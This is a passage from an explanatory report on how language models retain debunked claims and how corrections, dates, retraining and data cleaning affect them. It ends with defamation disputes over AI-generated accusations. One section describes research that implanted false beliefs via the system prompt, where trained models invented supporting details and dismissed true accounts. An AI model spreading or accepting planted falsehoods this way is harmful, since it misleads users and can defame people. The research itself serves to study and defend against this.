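A simpler option is to write the corrections into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. K.'s entry could be: "A news site reported on day 0 that police had arrested K. for fraud. It retracted the report on day 9. Police never arrested K." At about 40 tokens per entry, the 24 claims from the example audit would take roughly 1,000 tokens. Covering all of the estimated 2,700 to 5,800 claims that the model asserts would add 108,000 to 232,000 tokens to every conversation.

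A long list therefore needs a program to pick out the entries relevant to each question, which reintroduces some of the problems of search. Matching by name would find the entry about K. if a user asked "Did police arrest K.?" but not if they asked "Which port official did police arrest that month?"

A model may also reject what the list contains. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested this by putting false statements in a marked part of the system prompt. In one test with 80 statements, the open model Qwen3-8B accepted the statement in 30% of its answers, but it did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8% of all answers.

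The researchers also used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into words. The lens showed words such as "false" and "wrong" more strongly when the prompt contained a false statement than when it contained no statement. The model seems to have represented many of the statements as false.

The researchers wanted to implant beliefs, so they counted an answer as a failure if it named the prompt as its source. For a correction, naming the source is an advantage, because the user learns that a retraction exists. The low acceptance rate is more worrying, but it was measured on false statements, some of them absurd, such as that light travels more slowly than sound. A true correction about a little-known official is more plausible, but K.'s model has learned the false report and may reject the correction as false. The experiment did not include real corrections,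 so it cannot show which effect is stronger.

Training can make a model much more receptive to statements in the marked part of its prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents that each followed a matching false statement there, then tested it on new statements. On simple questions, the model used the new statement as its own knowledge in 9% of answers before this training, 65% after training on 100 statements, and 86% after 10,000. It still abandoned the statement when challenged more often than models trained on many documents about a single statement.

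A developer could train a model to accept corrections in the same way, but the model would accept a false entry just as readily. The trained models invented supporting details and called the true account outdated. Anyone who could edit the list could add a new false accusation, so the developer would have to control who can edit it.

A general warning about misinformation is shorter than a list but less dependable. When Han and colleagues added such a warning to the system prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini adopted fewer wrong answers, while the four open models showed no significant change.

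### When no search takes place

Retrieval leaves the false report in the weights, so the claim can return whenever the chatbot doesn't search. Suppose the false arrest claim appears in 90% of the chatbot's answers about K. without search and 10% with it. If the chatbot searches for 70% of the questions about K., the claim will appear in 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 34% of all answers. Making every answer with search correct would lower this only to 27%. Searching for 90% of the questions, with the same error rates, would lower it to 18%.

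Companies may also switch off a feature for particular queries. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the queries in the NPR test, and the failed queries that NPR passed on to Microsoft no longer produce a summary. This removes the false answer for those queries, but it doesn't correct the claim or affect queries that nobody has reported.

A failed search is harder for users to notice. If the search engine is down or finds nothing about K., the model can still write a fluent answer from its weights, and a user who has seen sources under earlier answers may assume this one has been checked too. The system should at least show that it found no source. It should also not treat an empty result as a sign that nobody retracted the report, because the search may have used the wrong words.

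Some models have no search tool. Companies build products on models without web access, and people run open models on their own computers. People using these models depend on what the model has learned about corrections, which Thelwall's offline tests suggest can be very little.

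## Can dates tell a model which account is current?

A model that cannot search has to resolve conflicts using what it learned in training, and one simple rule would be to prefer the newer account. The retraction came nine days after the report of K.'s arrest, so a model that applied this rule correctly would get K.'s case right. A model can get information about which account is newer in three ways. Developers can write dates into the training text or train on older text before newer text, or a program can show the model dates next to documents when it answers a question. All three work better for outdated facts than for debunked claims.

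### Dates written into training text

The simplest method puts a date prefix, such as "In 2024," before each passage. Training then proceeds as usual, but the model can use the date to predict the text that follows. It can therefore learn one answer for 2019 and another for 2024, rather than splitting probability between them as it would without dates.

*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), an early test of this idea, reported that a model trained with dates could learn from new data in a thirtieth of the steps that retraining took, with similar results and no loss of older knowledge. Some developers now add other kinds of prefix. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a language model, describes prefixes that give each text's type, language, domain and source. Late in training, the developers stop training the model to predict the prefix, so it serves only as context.

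*MAPLE* (2026) found that keeping information about where news articles came from gave a modest but consistent benefit. It suggests also using publication dates but does not test this, and it notes that the method only works when there are several valid answers to distinguish by label. "Who is the president?" meets this condition because it has a valid answer for each period, but a debunked claim such as "Police arrested K." does not, because it was never true.

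Suppose every page about K. carried its exact day. The false pages would date from before day 9 and the retractions from day 9 or later, so the model could learn a probability near 1 for the arrest before day 9 and near 0 from day 9 on, instead of 0.91 throughout. It would correctly answer a question dated today. But if a user asked whether police had arrested K. by day 5, it would wrongly answer yes, because it has learned the claim as true for nine days. A prefix that gave only the year would separate the two accounts only if New Year fell between them.

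Later repetition weakens the signal further. If 60 new articles repeat the claim after the retraction, they make up 60 of the 100 pages from day 9 onwards, and a model that learns one answer for that whole period gives the arrest a probability of 0.6. More precise dates could make this worse. If the retractions all appeared within a few days and the 60 articles came months later, the most recent pages would all report the arrest.

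### Questions without a date

A model that has learned both an old fact and its replacement may still give the old one when the question has no date. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested this with a reform that cut Vietnam's provinces from 63 to 34 on 1 July 2025. At least 20 of the 67 models tested had learned of the reform. When asked about old addresses with no date in the question, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised that share to as much as 100%.

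The position of the date also mattered. In a follow-up on 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt and turned off reasoning. Ten of the 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. The follow-up was unplanned and used single runs, but it suggests that developers can't rely on the date that chat software often adds. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that five of the six formatting templates it studied take that date from the computer's clock by default.

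One possible cause is that the models treat an earlier year as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimated the "current year" of 13 models from the verb tenses they used with different years. The estimates differed from the training cutoffs by an average of 0.85 years, so some models could be treating a year before the reform as the present. Another plausible cause is the large amount of text containing old addresses.

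### Medical guidelines from different years

Adding a date to a question is also an unreliable way to bring out a model's older knowledge. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, May 2026) introduced TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 questions about medical guidelines that professional societies had revised. Each question offers the current recommendation, an older one, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

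When asked about current guidelines, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the older one 15.1%. The team then changed the year in each question so that the older recommendation became the right answer. Each model's accuracy on these historical questions was only 25% to 54% of its accuracy on the current ones. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 scored 79.7% on current guidelines and 37.7% on historical ones.

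Another test asked models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that had learned when the guideline changed would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the right year. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases, and in 78.2% its answers followed no coherent pattern. Three of the five models never switched in the right year.

Search tools did not always help. One raised GPT-5's accuracy on historical guidelines by 14.1 points, while another lowered its accuracy on current ones by 3.2 points. In one failure, the system retrieved the right guideline along with other documents that may have conflicted with it.

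Guan and colleagues suggest that training may cause models to forget older guidelines. However, a model that ignored the year and gave the current advice would also do badly on the historical questions. The study covers outdated facts rather than debunked claims, since an old guideline was the official advice in its day. A model that answered every question in TempoMed-Bench correctly would have learned to change its answer with the year, but its answer about K.'s arrest should be "no" for every date.

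### Training in date order

Developers usually shuffle their training text. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model with 6 billion weights on web crawls from 2018 to 2025 in date order. They compared it with a model of the same size trained on shuffled crawls from 2020 to 2024. They tested both models on facts that change, such as who coaches a team. Each question included the year, and most had four answers to choose from.

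The shuffled model fell almost to chance on facts from 2024, although its training data covered that year. The ordered model did better on recent facts than on older ones, scoring 38.6% on 2024 and 32.4% on 2020. Its training data also included crawls from 2025, which the shuffled model's did not. This does not explain the whole pattern, because versions saved after each year's data also did best on recent facts. The researchers tried to recover older knowledge by combining the yearly versions and by repeating text from 2020 at the end of training. Neither solved the problem, and both made the model worse on recent facts.

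Training in date order may not help K. much, because a crawl collects whatever is online, including old pages. If most of the 400 sites leave the false report up, later crawls may collect it again, and the claim will then appear in the training data both before and after the retraction. The ordered model also learned much less about obscure subjects. On 2024 questions answered in its own words, it scored about 0.4 out of 1 for the most popular tenth of subjects and 0.10 to 0.15 for the least popular half.

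Combining date order with date prefixes doesn't simply add their benefits. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained small models on invented biographies in which people changed jobs between 2000 and 2024. They either sorted each person's records by date or shuffled them, and included or left out a prefix such as "In 2010,". They measured how much the year could help a model as

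R = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y).

Here V is the value to predict (such as an employer), I identifies the person and the type of fact, and Y is the year. H is the remaining uncertainty about V, in bits, so R is the uncertainty the year removes. In date order, 99% of consecutive records about a person gave the same value, and the year removed at most 0.01 bits per record. In shuffled text, it removed 0.69 bits. Learning from the dates therefore does little to improve a model's predictions during training in date order, and models trained this way did poorly on questions about earlier years even when every record had a date.

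The ordered models also needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to change a fact or learn a new one. This could make a later correction easier to teach, but a later false report would presumably be just as easy.

### Traces of when a model learned something

Training order can leave a trace in a model even when the text contains no dates. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for such a trace in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a meaningless alias, so that the model's earlier training could not help. They then split the aliases into six groups and trained the model on one group after another, going through each group's questions and answers five times.

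Afterwards they asked the model a new kind of question about each alias and recorded its internal activity. When they averaged the activity for each group and plotted the averages in two dimensions, the six points lay roughly on a straight line, in the order the model had learned the groups. They also trained probes, like those used to detect outdated facts, to tell the first group's aliases from the sixth group's. The probes were right more than 90% of the time on aliases they hadn't been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. Groups the model had learned one after the other were harder to tell apart.

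The researchers next trained the model for 30 more rounds on all six groups mixed together, so nothing in the training favored preserving the distinction. The probes' accuracy fell to about 63%, still above chance. In a version with more natural aliases and wording, it fell from about 80% to about 60%. When the model was trained on mixed data from the start, the probes scored 50%, so the trace came from the training order. Differences in the strength of the activity or in the model's confidence did not fully explain the trace.

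With extra training, a model that had learned two groups in sequence could report which group an alias belonged to, and so whether it was learned first or second. It was correct for 79.8% of aliases that the extra training had not covered.

None of this shows that a model prefers the later of two accounts, because each alias belonged to a single group and the model never had to choose between an earlier and a later claim about the same person. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not claim that models use the trace when answering ordinary questions, and they leave conflicting statements to future work.

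One of their smaller experiments is closer to K.'s case. They trained a model in two stages, with every alias appearing in both but with different questions in each. Probes correctly identified which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and this signal disappeared after mixed training. The lasting trace seems to reflect when the model last trained on a person rather than when it learned each claim about them. The false report and the retraction are both about K., so the trace may not distinguish them.

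Repetition also affects the trace. Training on one group for 15 rounds instead of five moved that group further towards the recent end of the line. The researchers expect that a large enough difference could reverse the order of two groups, so with 400 reports and 40 retractions, the older account could look like the newer one.

### Dates shown with documents

Dates have a much stronger effect when the model can read them in the prompt, as in Gracia's side-by-side test of labeled passages. But a model may also follow a date that has no bearing on which text is right. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), Fang, Tao and colleagues added artificial publication dates to passages and asked models to rank the passages. The dates reversed the models' preference between two equally relevant passages in up to 25% of cases on average. The effect was weaker in larger models, but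 every model showed it.

A document can also have several dates. A web page has a publication date, perhaps a revision date, and a collection date, when a crawler saved it. An old page saved today has a new collection date but old text. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this misleads models. The models received an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page, and a question about a date when the newer version was correct. For example, the older version might list an ice hockey player's former team and the newer one his current team.

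In one condition, the newer version's collection date matched the date in the question and the older version's was a day later. In the other, the researchers swapped the two collection dates but left the texts and revision dates unchanged. The swap lowered accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five open models. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. In a smaller test, the researchers told the models not to choose by collection date, and the swap still lowered accuracy by 37.9 to 50.8 points.

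GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points on the same smaller set of pages. The effect was also small in the open models when both collection dates were months after the date in the question. The risk is therefore greatest when a weaker model answers a question about today from an old page collected today. Publication dates can also be wrong, for example when someone scans old print and assigns it the wrong year (*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, 2025).

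### When the newest account is false

Even accurate dates don't show which account is true. The false report about K. was the newest account when it appeared, so a model that favored newer text would have chosen it over years of accurate pages. The table adds a few events to K.'s timeline and compares two rules. One selects the page with the latest date, and the other does the same after removing any page whose claim a correction has withdrawn.

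| Day | Event | Latest date | Withdrawn claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | A trade journal profiles K. | No arrest | No arrest |
| 0 | The news site reports the arrest | Arrest | Arrest |
| 9 | The site retracts its report | No arrest | No arrest |
| 30 | A magazine repeats the old story | Arrest | No arrest, if someone matches the story to the retraction |
| 60 | A crawler saves the original report again | Arrest, if the system uses collection dates | No arrest |

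A search engine that ranks pages by date has the same weakness. Neither rule helps between day 0 and day 9, because no correction exists yet.

Choosing the latest version available on the date in the question causes a different error. Oh and colleagues found that this method improved answers about changing facts, but they warn that it can discard later corrections. If a user asks whether police had arrested K. by day 5, the system will consider only pages from day 5 or earlier. It will leave out the later retraction, which is the only page that gives the right answer.

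### What a correction link adds

A correction link records which report a notice withdraws and why. For K., the link could read, "This notice withdraws the report from day 0. Police never arrested K." A date shows only that the notice came after the report, and a follow-up article that confirms the arrest or reports K.'s release would also come after it.

The link also shows that the correction applies to the past. If K. leaves the port on day 200, "K. works at the port" stops being true that day but remains true of the earlier period. The retraction appeared on day 9, but it shows that the claim about K.'s arrest was never true, even on day 0. To record this difference, a system needs to store both the date a source made a statement and the period in which the statement was true, which is empty for the arrest.

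Links also keep working when the order changes. If the crawler saves the withdrawn report again on day 60, the report gets a new date, but the retraction still applies to it. If the site later finds that the retraction was mistaken, it can publish a new notice withdrawing the retraction. The system can then accept the new evidence without also accepting every magazine article that repeats the old story.

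The main disadvantage of links is that they are much rarer than dates. Most pages have some kind of date, but for most of the retracted papers Gracia checked, nothing in the dataset mentioned the retraction. Matching a notice to the wrong report could also suppress a report that is true.

None of the experiments described here trained a model on correction links. Printing the link above the false report may do little, since in Slocum's tests disclaimers hardly weakened what models learned from plausible false stories. A developer could instead use the links before training to find the withdrawn reports, then remove them or replace them with the corrected account. Dates would still be useful for facts that really changed, such as where K. works.

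## How quickly does retraining on newer data clear old claims?

A developer can also leave a debunked claim alone and wait for the next model. If that model's training text contains enough of the correction, the claim may disappear without anyone having found it, whereas editing and targeted training only correct claims that an audit has found. But the wait can be long, and newer text can contain the old claim too.

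### Three ways to train on newer text

With full retraining, nothing carries over from the old model, but the new one can learn the claim again from old pages in its training data. Full retraining is also by far the most expensive option. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 computer chips (GPUs) in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

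Continued pretraining takes much less compute than training a new model from scratch. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, ran their updates on one machine with eight GPUs, though their models had at most 8 billion weights. The smaller of their two text collections held 6 billion tokens, at most 0.3% of what any of the models had originally trained on. But the model starts with the debunked claim already in its weights, and the new text has to overcome it.

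Developers can also split continued pretraining into small regular updates, such as monthly ones, so that new text reaches the weights sooner. *When to Review* (2026) explains that updates on new text alone can erase earlier knowledge. The usual protection is replay, which mixes older text into each update, but that text may include the false claim.

### How long a retraction waits

Let T be the number of months between one model's cutoff and the next, and L the number of months from a cutoff to the model's release. A retraction can appear at any time between two cutoffs, so it waits T/2 months on average for the next one. It then waits another L months for the release. The average wait is therefore

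L + T/2,

and the longest is L + T. With T = 6 and L = 8, a retraction waits 11 months on average and 14 at most.

Recent gaps between cutoff and release are shorter than that. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists release dates and stated cutoffs for several models. The table adds dates from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* and *GPT-5.2* pages, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page and 9to5Mac. Where a company gives only a month for the cutoff, the gap runs from the end of that month.

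| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 10 months |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 August 2025 | December 2025 | 3 to 4 months |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 (date of the listed version) | 5 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5 months |
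| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 3 months |

OpenAI's last three cutoffs in the table are about 2.5 months apart. With T = 2.5 and L = 4.5, a retraction waits just under 6 months on average and 7 at most. Anthropic's cutoffs moved from August 2025 to January 2026 and then to June 2026. With T = 5 and L = 3, the average wait is 5.5 months and the longest is 8. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) had already noted that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates.

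Some retractions wait much longer. If the news site had retracted its story about K. on 1 October 2024, the retraction would have just missed GPT-5's cutoff. The next model in the table, GPT-5.2, came out 14 months later. Long gaps also matter more than a plain average suggests, because more retractions fall into them. For gaps T₁, T₂ and so on, the average wait for the next cutoff is

(T₁² + T₂² + …) / (2(T₁ + T₂ + …)).

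The gaps between the five OpenAI cutoffs are 335, 92, 77 and 73 days. Half their average is 72 days, but the formula gives 114 days.

T has to be the time between cutoffs, because a new release may not contain newer data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A user who moved from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 got a newer model but no more recent corrections. A stated cutoff also may not apply to every subject. Google says some of Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge stops at January 2025, 19 months before the model's release.

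### When the next model keeps the claim

The formula assumes that the first model with a later cutoff drops the claim. Suppose instead that each new model keeps it with probability p, independently of the last. The claim then survives an average of p/(1 − p) extra models, and the average wait becomes

L + T/2 + Tp/(1 − p).

With T = 6, L = 8 and p = 0.3, this is about 13.6 months instead of 11.

It is optimistic to assume that a claim's chance of surviving each new model is independent of whether it survived the last one. Successive models train on much of the same text, so a claim that survives one round of training is more likely to survive the next. Suppose that three quarters of claims have a 10% chance of surviving each new model and the rest have a 90% chance. The average chance for a new claim is still 30%, but the average time for a claim to disappear rises to 25 months. After three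 models, 18% of the claims remain, compared with 3% if every claim had a 30% chance. The retracted claim about the cheetah fossil is probably in the group with a 90% chance.

A correction may also need time to spread before it affects a model. *LibEvoBench* (2026) found a similar delay in models' knowledge of code libraries. Scores on functions that change between versions fell by 4.8 points towards the newest releases, even among releases from before the models' cutoffs, while scores on unchanged functions did not fall. *LibEvoBench* attributes the decline to the small amount of code that used the newest versions at the time of training. If it takes six months for enough pages to mention a retraction, those six months are added to the wait. K.'s retraction may never appear on enough pages, because few people will write about it again.

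### Monthly updates against full retraining

*TiC-LM*, by Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), is the largest public comparison of updating a model with training new ones from scratch. They divided 114 releases of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024, into monthly collections. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on the first collection and then updated it once for each of the others. They also trained seven models from scratch, roughly one every two years. The seven models took 1.16 trillion tokens in total, about 2.6 times as many as the 440 billion used for the updated model.

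The researchers measured each method's average training penalty, −log p, on pages they had kept out of training. The table shows how much higher this penalty was than that of a model trained from scratch on all the months. Lower is better, and a negative number means the method beat that model.

| Method | Pages from earlier months | Pages from the current month |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly updates, new text only | 0.082 | −0.011 |
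| Monthly updates, half of the text replayed | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Full retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

When half of each update was replayed old data, the lower-compute method predicted old pages almost as well as full retraining did. It predicted current pages better, because a model retrained every two years is often out of date. The replay method in the table also made smaller changes to the weights as the years went on. Full retraining still did better on some subjects, including the documentation of NumPy, a long-established code library.

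Replay hurt performance on the current documentation of PyTorch, a newer library that changes quickly. It raised the penalty from −0.002 to 0.032, apparently because much of the replayed text came from before the library existed. Replay may cause a similar problem for debunked claims, because the older text contains the error. This is an inference, since the benchmark measures how well models predict text and does not test for false claims.

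More frequent updates also shorten the wait only modestly. With L at 8 months, cutting T from 6 months to 1 lowers the average wait from 11 months to 8.5. If OpenAI updated monthly instead of every 2.5 months, its recent pace, it would save about three weeks. Most of the remaining delay comes after the cutoff, when the company trains, tests and prepares the model for release.

### Six models trained on later web pages

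Öncel's team studied a single round of updating in more detail. They took six open models from the OLMo2, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion weights, and continued their pretraining on educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff. They then tested the models on Daily Oracle, a set of true-or-false and multiple-choice questions that a program generates from each day's news.

On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by an average of 0.043 on questions about events after the cutoff and 0.027 on questions about earlier events. Five of the six models improved on each set of questions. Across 13 tests of general ability, each model's average changed by no more than 0.01. The gains are small and probably slightly overstated, because they compare each original model with the best of its updated versions. Repeating the training for two of the models changed their scores by up to 0.015.

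The average can improve even when many correct answers become wrong, so Öncel and colleagues also counted changes in each direction. The table gives the results for true-or-false questions as percentages of all questions in each group.

| Model | Earlier events: wrong to right | Earlier events: right to wrong | Later events: wrong to right | Later events: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | 25.3 | 13.1 |
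| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| OLMo2 1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | 21.5 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | 18.1 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | 16.0 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 11.8 |

Across all 191 results from the different models and settings, gains and losses rose together. For every ten additional correct answers a model gained, it lost about six that it had previously got right. No setting produced large gains with almost no losses.

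Some of these losses must be changed guesses rather than forgotten facts. The original models had no training text about the later events, so any right answers they gave were guesses or inferences, yet the updates reversed 12% to 17% of the answers in that group too. Some of the gains must also be changed guesses.

Two other results suggest that much of the improvement did not come from learning the news. The team wrote extra questions about events after the newest training text, which the models could not have learned about, and the average score on those still rose by 0.028. They also updated Llama 3.2 3B in three steps, each with six months of text. Its score on questions about the first half of 2025 rose from 0.507 to 0.566 after the first step, which contained only text from early 2024. The next two steps, including the one with text from 2025, added just 0.023. The updates seem to have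 made the models better at answering this sort of question in general, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that a model has learned that K.'s arrest never happened.

The three-step experiment had encouraging results for repeated updates. The model's final score on events before 2024 was 0.535, almost the same as its original 0.536, and its scores on later periods were close to those from a single large update. The improvements also remained after later training to follow instructions.

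Updates can be short, since gains levelled off within the first third of training in the two models the team checked. For two of three models, training on 40 billion tokens did no better than training on the 6 billion highest-quality tokens. But the quality filter favors pages that help people learn a subject, so it would probably exclude a short notice retracting a local news story.

### Pages that crawlers visit again

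Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the crawls were new. Crawlers had visited the others before, though the pages there may have changed since. Öncel and colleagues think the models forgot so little because these repeat addresses gave each update a lot of text like the text they had first learned from. They did not train a comparison model on new addresses only, but the benefit of deliberate replay in *TiC-LM* supports the explanation.

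A model may relearn old falsehoods through the same process, because a crawler that returns to an unchanged page collects its errors along with its facts. This is an inference, since the study did not test debunked claims. Suppose the next crawl finds all 40 retractions about K. for the first time and revisits 300 of the 400 false pages. False pages then make up 300/340, or 88%, of the update's text about K.'s arrest. In Churina's experiments, false answers became more common as the share of false text in an update rose, so this update might strengthen the claim even though it contains every retraction.

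Training only on pages from new addresses would remove the 300 false pages, but it would also remove the revisited pages that keep the model from forgetting what else it has learned. A better approach is to keep most of the revisited pages and remove those with withdrawn claims.

Newer replay methods could make the problem worse. The method in *When to Review* brings a passage back sooner if the model has become worse at predicting it. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that increases replay as forgetting appears. Both are sensible ways to protect true knowledge, but a correction that starts to work also makes the model worse at predicting the false report. Unless someone has removed the report from the stored text, the program may treat this as forgetting and show the report to the model again.

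### Cleaning the text before a run

Before each training run, a developer can delete withdrawn reports from the text or replace them with corrected accounts. The table shows how each choice changes the probability of K.'s arrest in the simplified calculation, assuming the 40 retractions stay in the text.

| False pages found (of 400) | If the developer deletes them | If the developer replaces them |
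|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 360 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 396 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Deleting 90% of the false pages still leaves an even chance that the model repeats the claim, because 40 false pages remain against 40 retractions. Replacing the deleted pages with retractions lowers that chance to 0.09. The replacements need to be worded differently from one another, or deduplication may remove most of them. Adding a warning to each false page would probably lower the chance much less, as in Slocum's tests.

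These figures apply to full retraining. In continued pretraining, the model has already learned the claim, and cleaning the new text only stops it from learning the claim again. When Tian and Rizoiu left false capitals out of later training, the models kept giving the false answers. An update therefore needs text that states the correction, and the developer should clean any old training text being reused as well as the new crawl.

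The developer should keep the retractions so that the model loses the claim and learns the correction. A program that searches for K.'s name and "fraud" might also delete accurate reports about another official's conviction.

Deduplication can remove corrections by accident. Publishers often correct an article by changing a sentence or adding a note, and a program that compares whole pages may discard the new version as a copy of the old one. *TiC-LM* therefore normally removed duplicates only within each month. Removing them across ten-month periods slightly improved prediction of changed Wikipedia passages but worsened prediction of NumPy's documentation. The test did not measure the effect on corrections separately. It would be safer to keep only the latest version of each page, which would also remove the uncorrected text wherever the publisher has fixed the original article.

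Nobody appears to have measured how much removing retracted papers from training data reduces how often a model asserts their claims. Researchers could test this with a public dataset in which Gracia found about 12,200 retracted papers. They could train one small model on the full dataset and another on a copy without those papers, then ask both about the papers' findings.

### Older models that stay in use

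A corrected model helps only the people who use it. Companies often build products on one version of a model, and OpenAI lets them lock in that version to keep its behavior consistent, which also preserves its errors. OpenAI does not let customers train GPT-6 Astra further, so a business that finds a debunked claim in that model has to rely on search or on corrections in the prompt.

Models can stay available long after their training data ends. The tracking page *GPT-5* lists the model's retirement date as 11 December 2026, more than two years after its cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (November 2026) includes tests of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023. Anthropic promises to keep Claude Fable 5 available until at least June 2027, 16 months after its data ends, although the company has already released models with later cutoffs.

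Suppose a new model states the false claim about K. in 10% of its answers and the older models do so in 90%. If a quarter of all questions about K. still go to the older models, the claim will appear in 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30% of answers, three times the new model's rate. A company can reduce this by retiring old versions sooner or by giving them the same search tools and corrections as the new one. It can't do this with open models, because people can keep running their downloaded copies indefinitely.

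## What happens when the false claim is about a living person?

Waiting several months for the next model matters little when the false claim is about a fossil cheetah, but in that time an employer, a bank and a neighbor might each ask a chatbot about K. A living person can also demand a correction, and in many countries that demand has some legal backing.

### Why people are a hard case

Most people appear on very few web pages, so one false story can supply most of what a model has learned about them. People also share names, and one of K.'s namesakes may have a real conviction. Chatbots already confuse people with similar names. For example, they wrongly flagged papers by people who shared only Joachim Boldt's surname and first initial. A correction can likewise clear a namesake whom a court did convict.

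Many accusations are partly true. Suppose police really had arrested K. and a court had later acquitted K. The sentence "Police arrested K." would still be accurate, so it shouldn't be deleted. But a model that mentioned only the arrest would lead many people to assume that K. was guilty, so its answer should include the acquittal. An audit that looks only for false sentences would miss this omission.

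### The lawsuits so far

PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counted at least six defamation lawsuits over AI output in the United States in two years. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, reviewed five disputes from the United States and Australia and found that none had ended in an award of damages by 15 November 2026. The table covers four of those five and two others.

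| Dispute | What the AI product allegedly said | Apparent kind of error | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement | Invented | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Starbuck had a criminal record and faced sexual assault accusations | Invented | A judge let the case proceed in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | Keene was serving a life sentence | Mix-up, alongside a real drug conviction | A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene amended it in October |
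| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company | Mix-up | Back in state court since January 2026, with no reported ruling on the claim itself |
| Two Munich publishers against Google | The publishers were known for dubious practices | Mix-up | The court issued a preliminary injunction, and Google planned to appeal |
| Brian Hood and OpenAI | A court had jailed Hood for bribery | Mix-up | Hood decided not to sue |

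In each of these disputes, the false statement apparently had no source, so none of them is about a debunked claim. The mix-ups are invented claims too, although parts of them come from true reports about other people. Hood, an Australian mayor, had helped to expose the bribery that ChatGPT accused him of. According to *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (Mealey's, 2025), Minnesota's attorney general had taken action against several other solar companies, and Google's summary allegedly added Wolf River to the defendants. James Keene worked as an FBI informant against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and the life sentence may be Hall's. Pages about Keene's story would mention both men, so this could be the kind of error that Kang and Choi found with Google and Bell Labs.

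Only *Walters* has reached a final judgment in the trial court, and its facts were unusually weak for the plaintiff. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit, and it made up an accusation against the radio host Mark Walters. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, gives three separate reasons why Walters lost. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, since Riehl had seen several warnings and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Second, Walters offered no evidence that OpenAI had been less careful than a reasonable publisher, and the court held that knowing a product can make mistakes is not negligence in itself. Third, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

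The judge in Keene's case did not think this reasoning applied to search. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which the judge wrote that someone who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" wants facts, not AI work product. Google's summaries linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements, but the judge doubted that many users would check it. Google also relied on its standard warning that the summaries may include mistakes. Keene disputes that the warning appeared, and a judge has to accept a plaintiff's factual allegations at this stage.

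Three of the four statements in Keene's original complaint went forward. The statement that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking" did not go forward, and it was much closer to the truth than the others. He had pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs, though the conviction has since been removed from his record.

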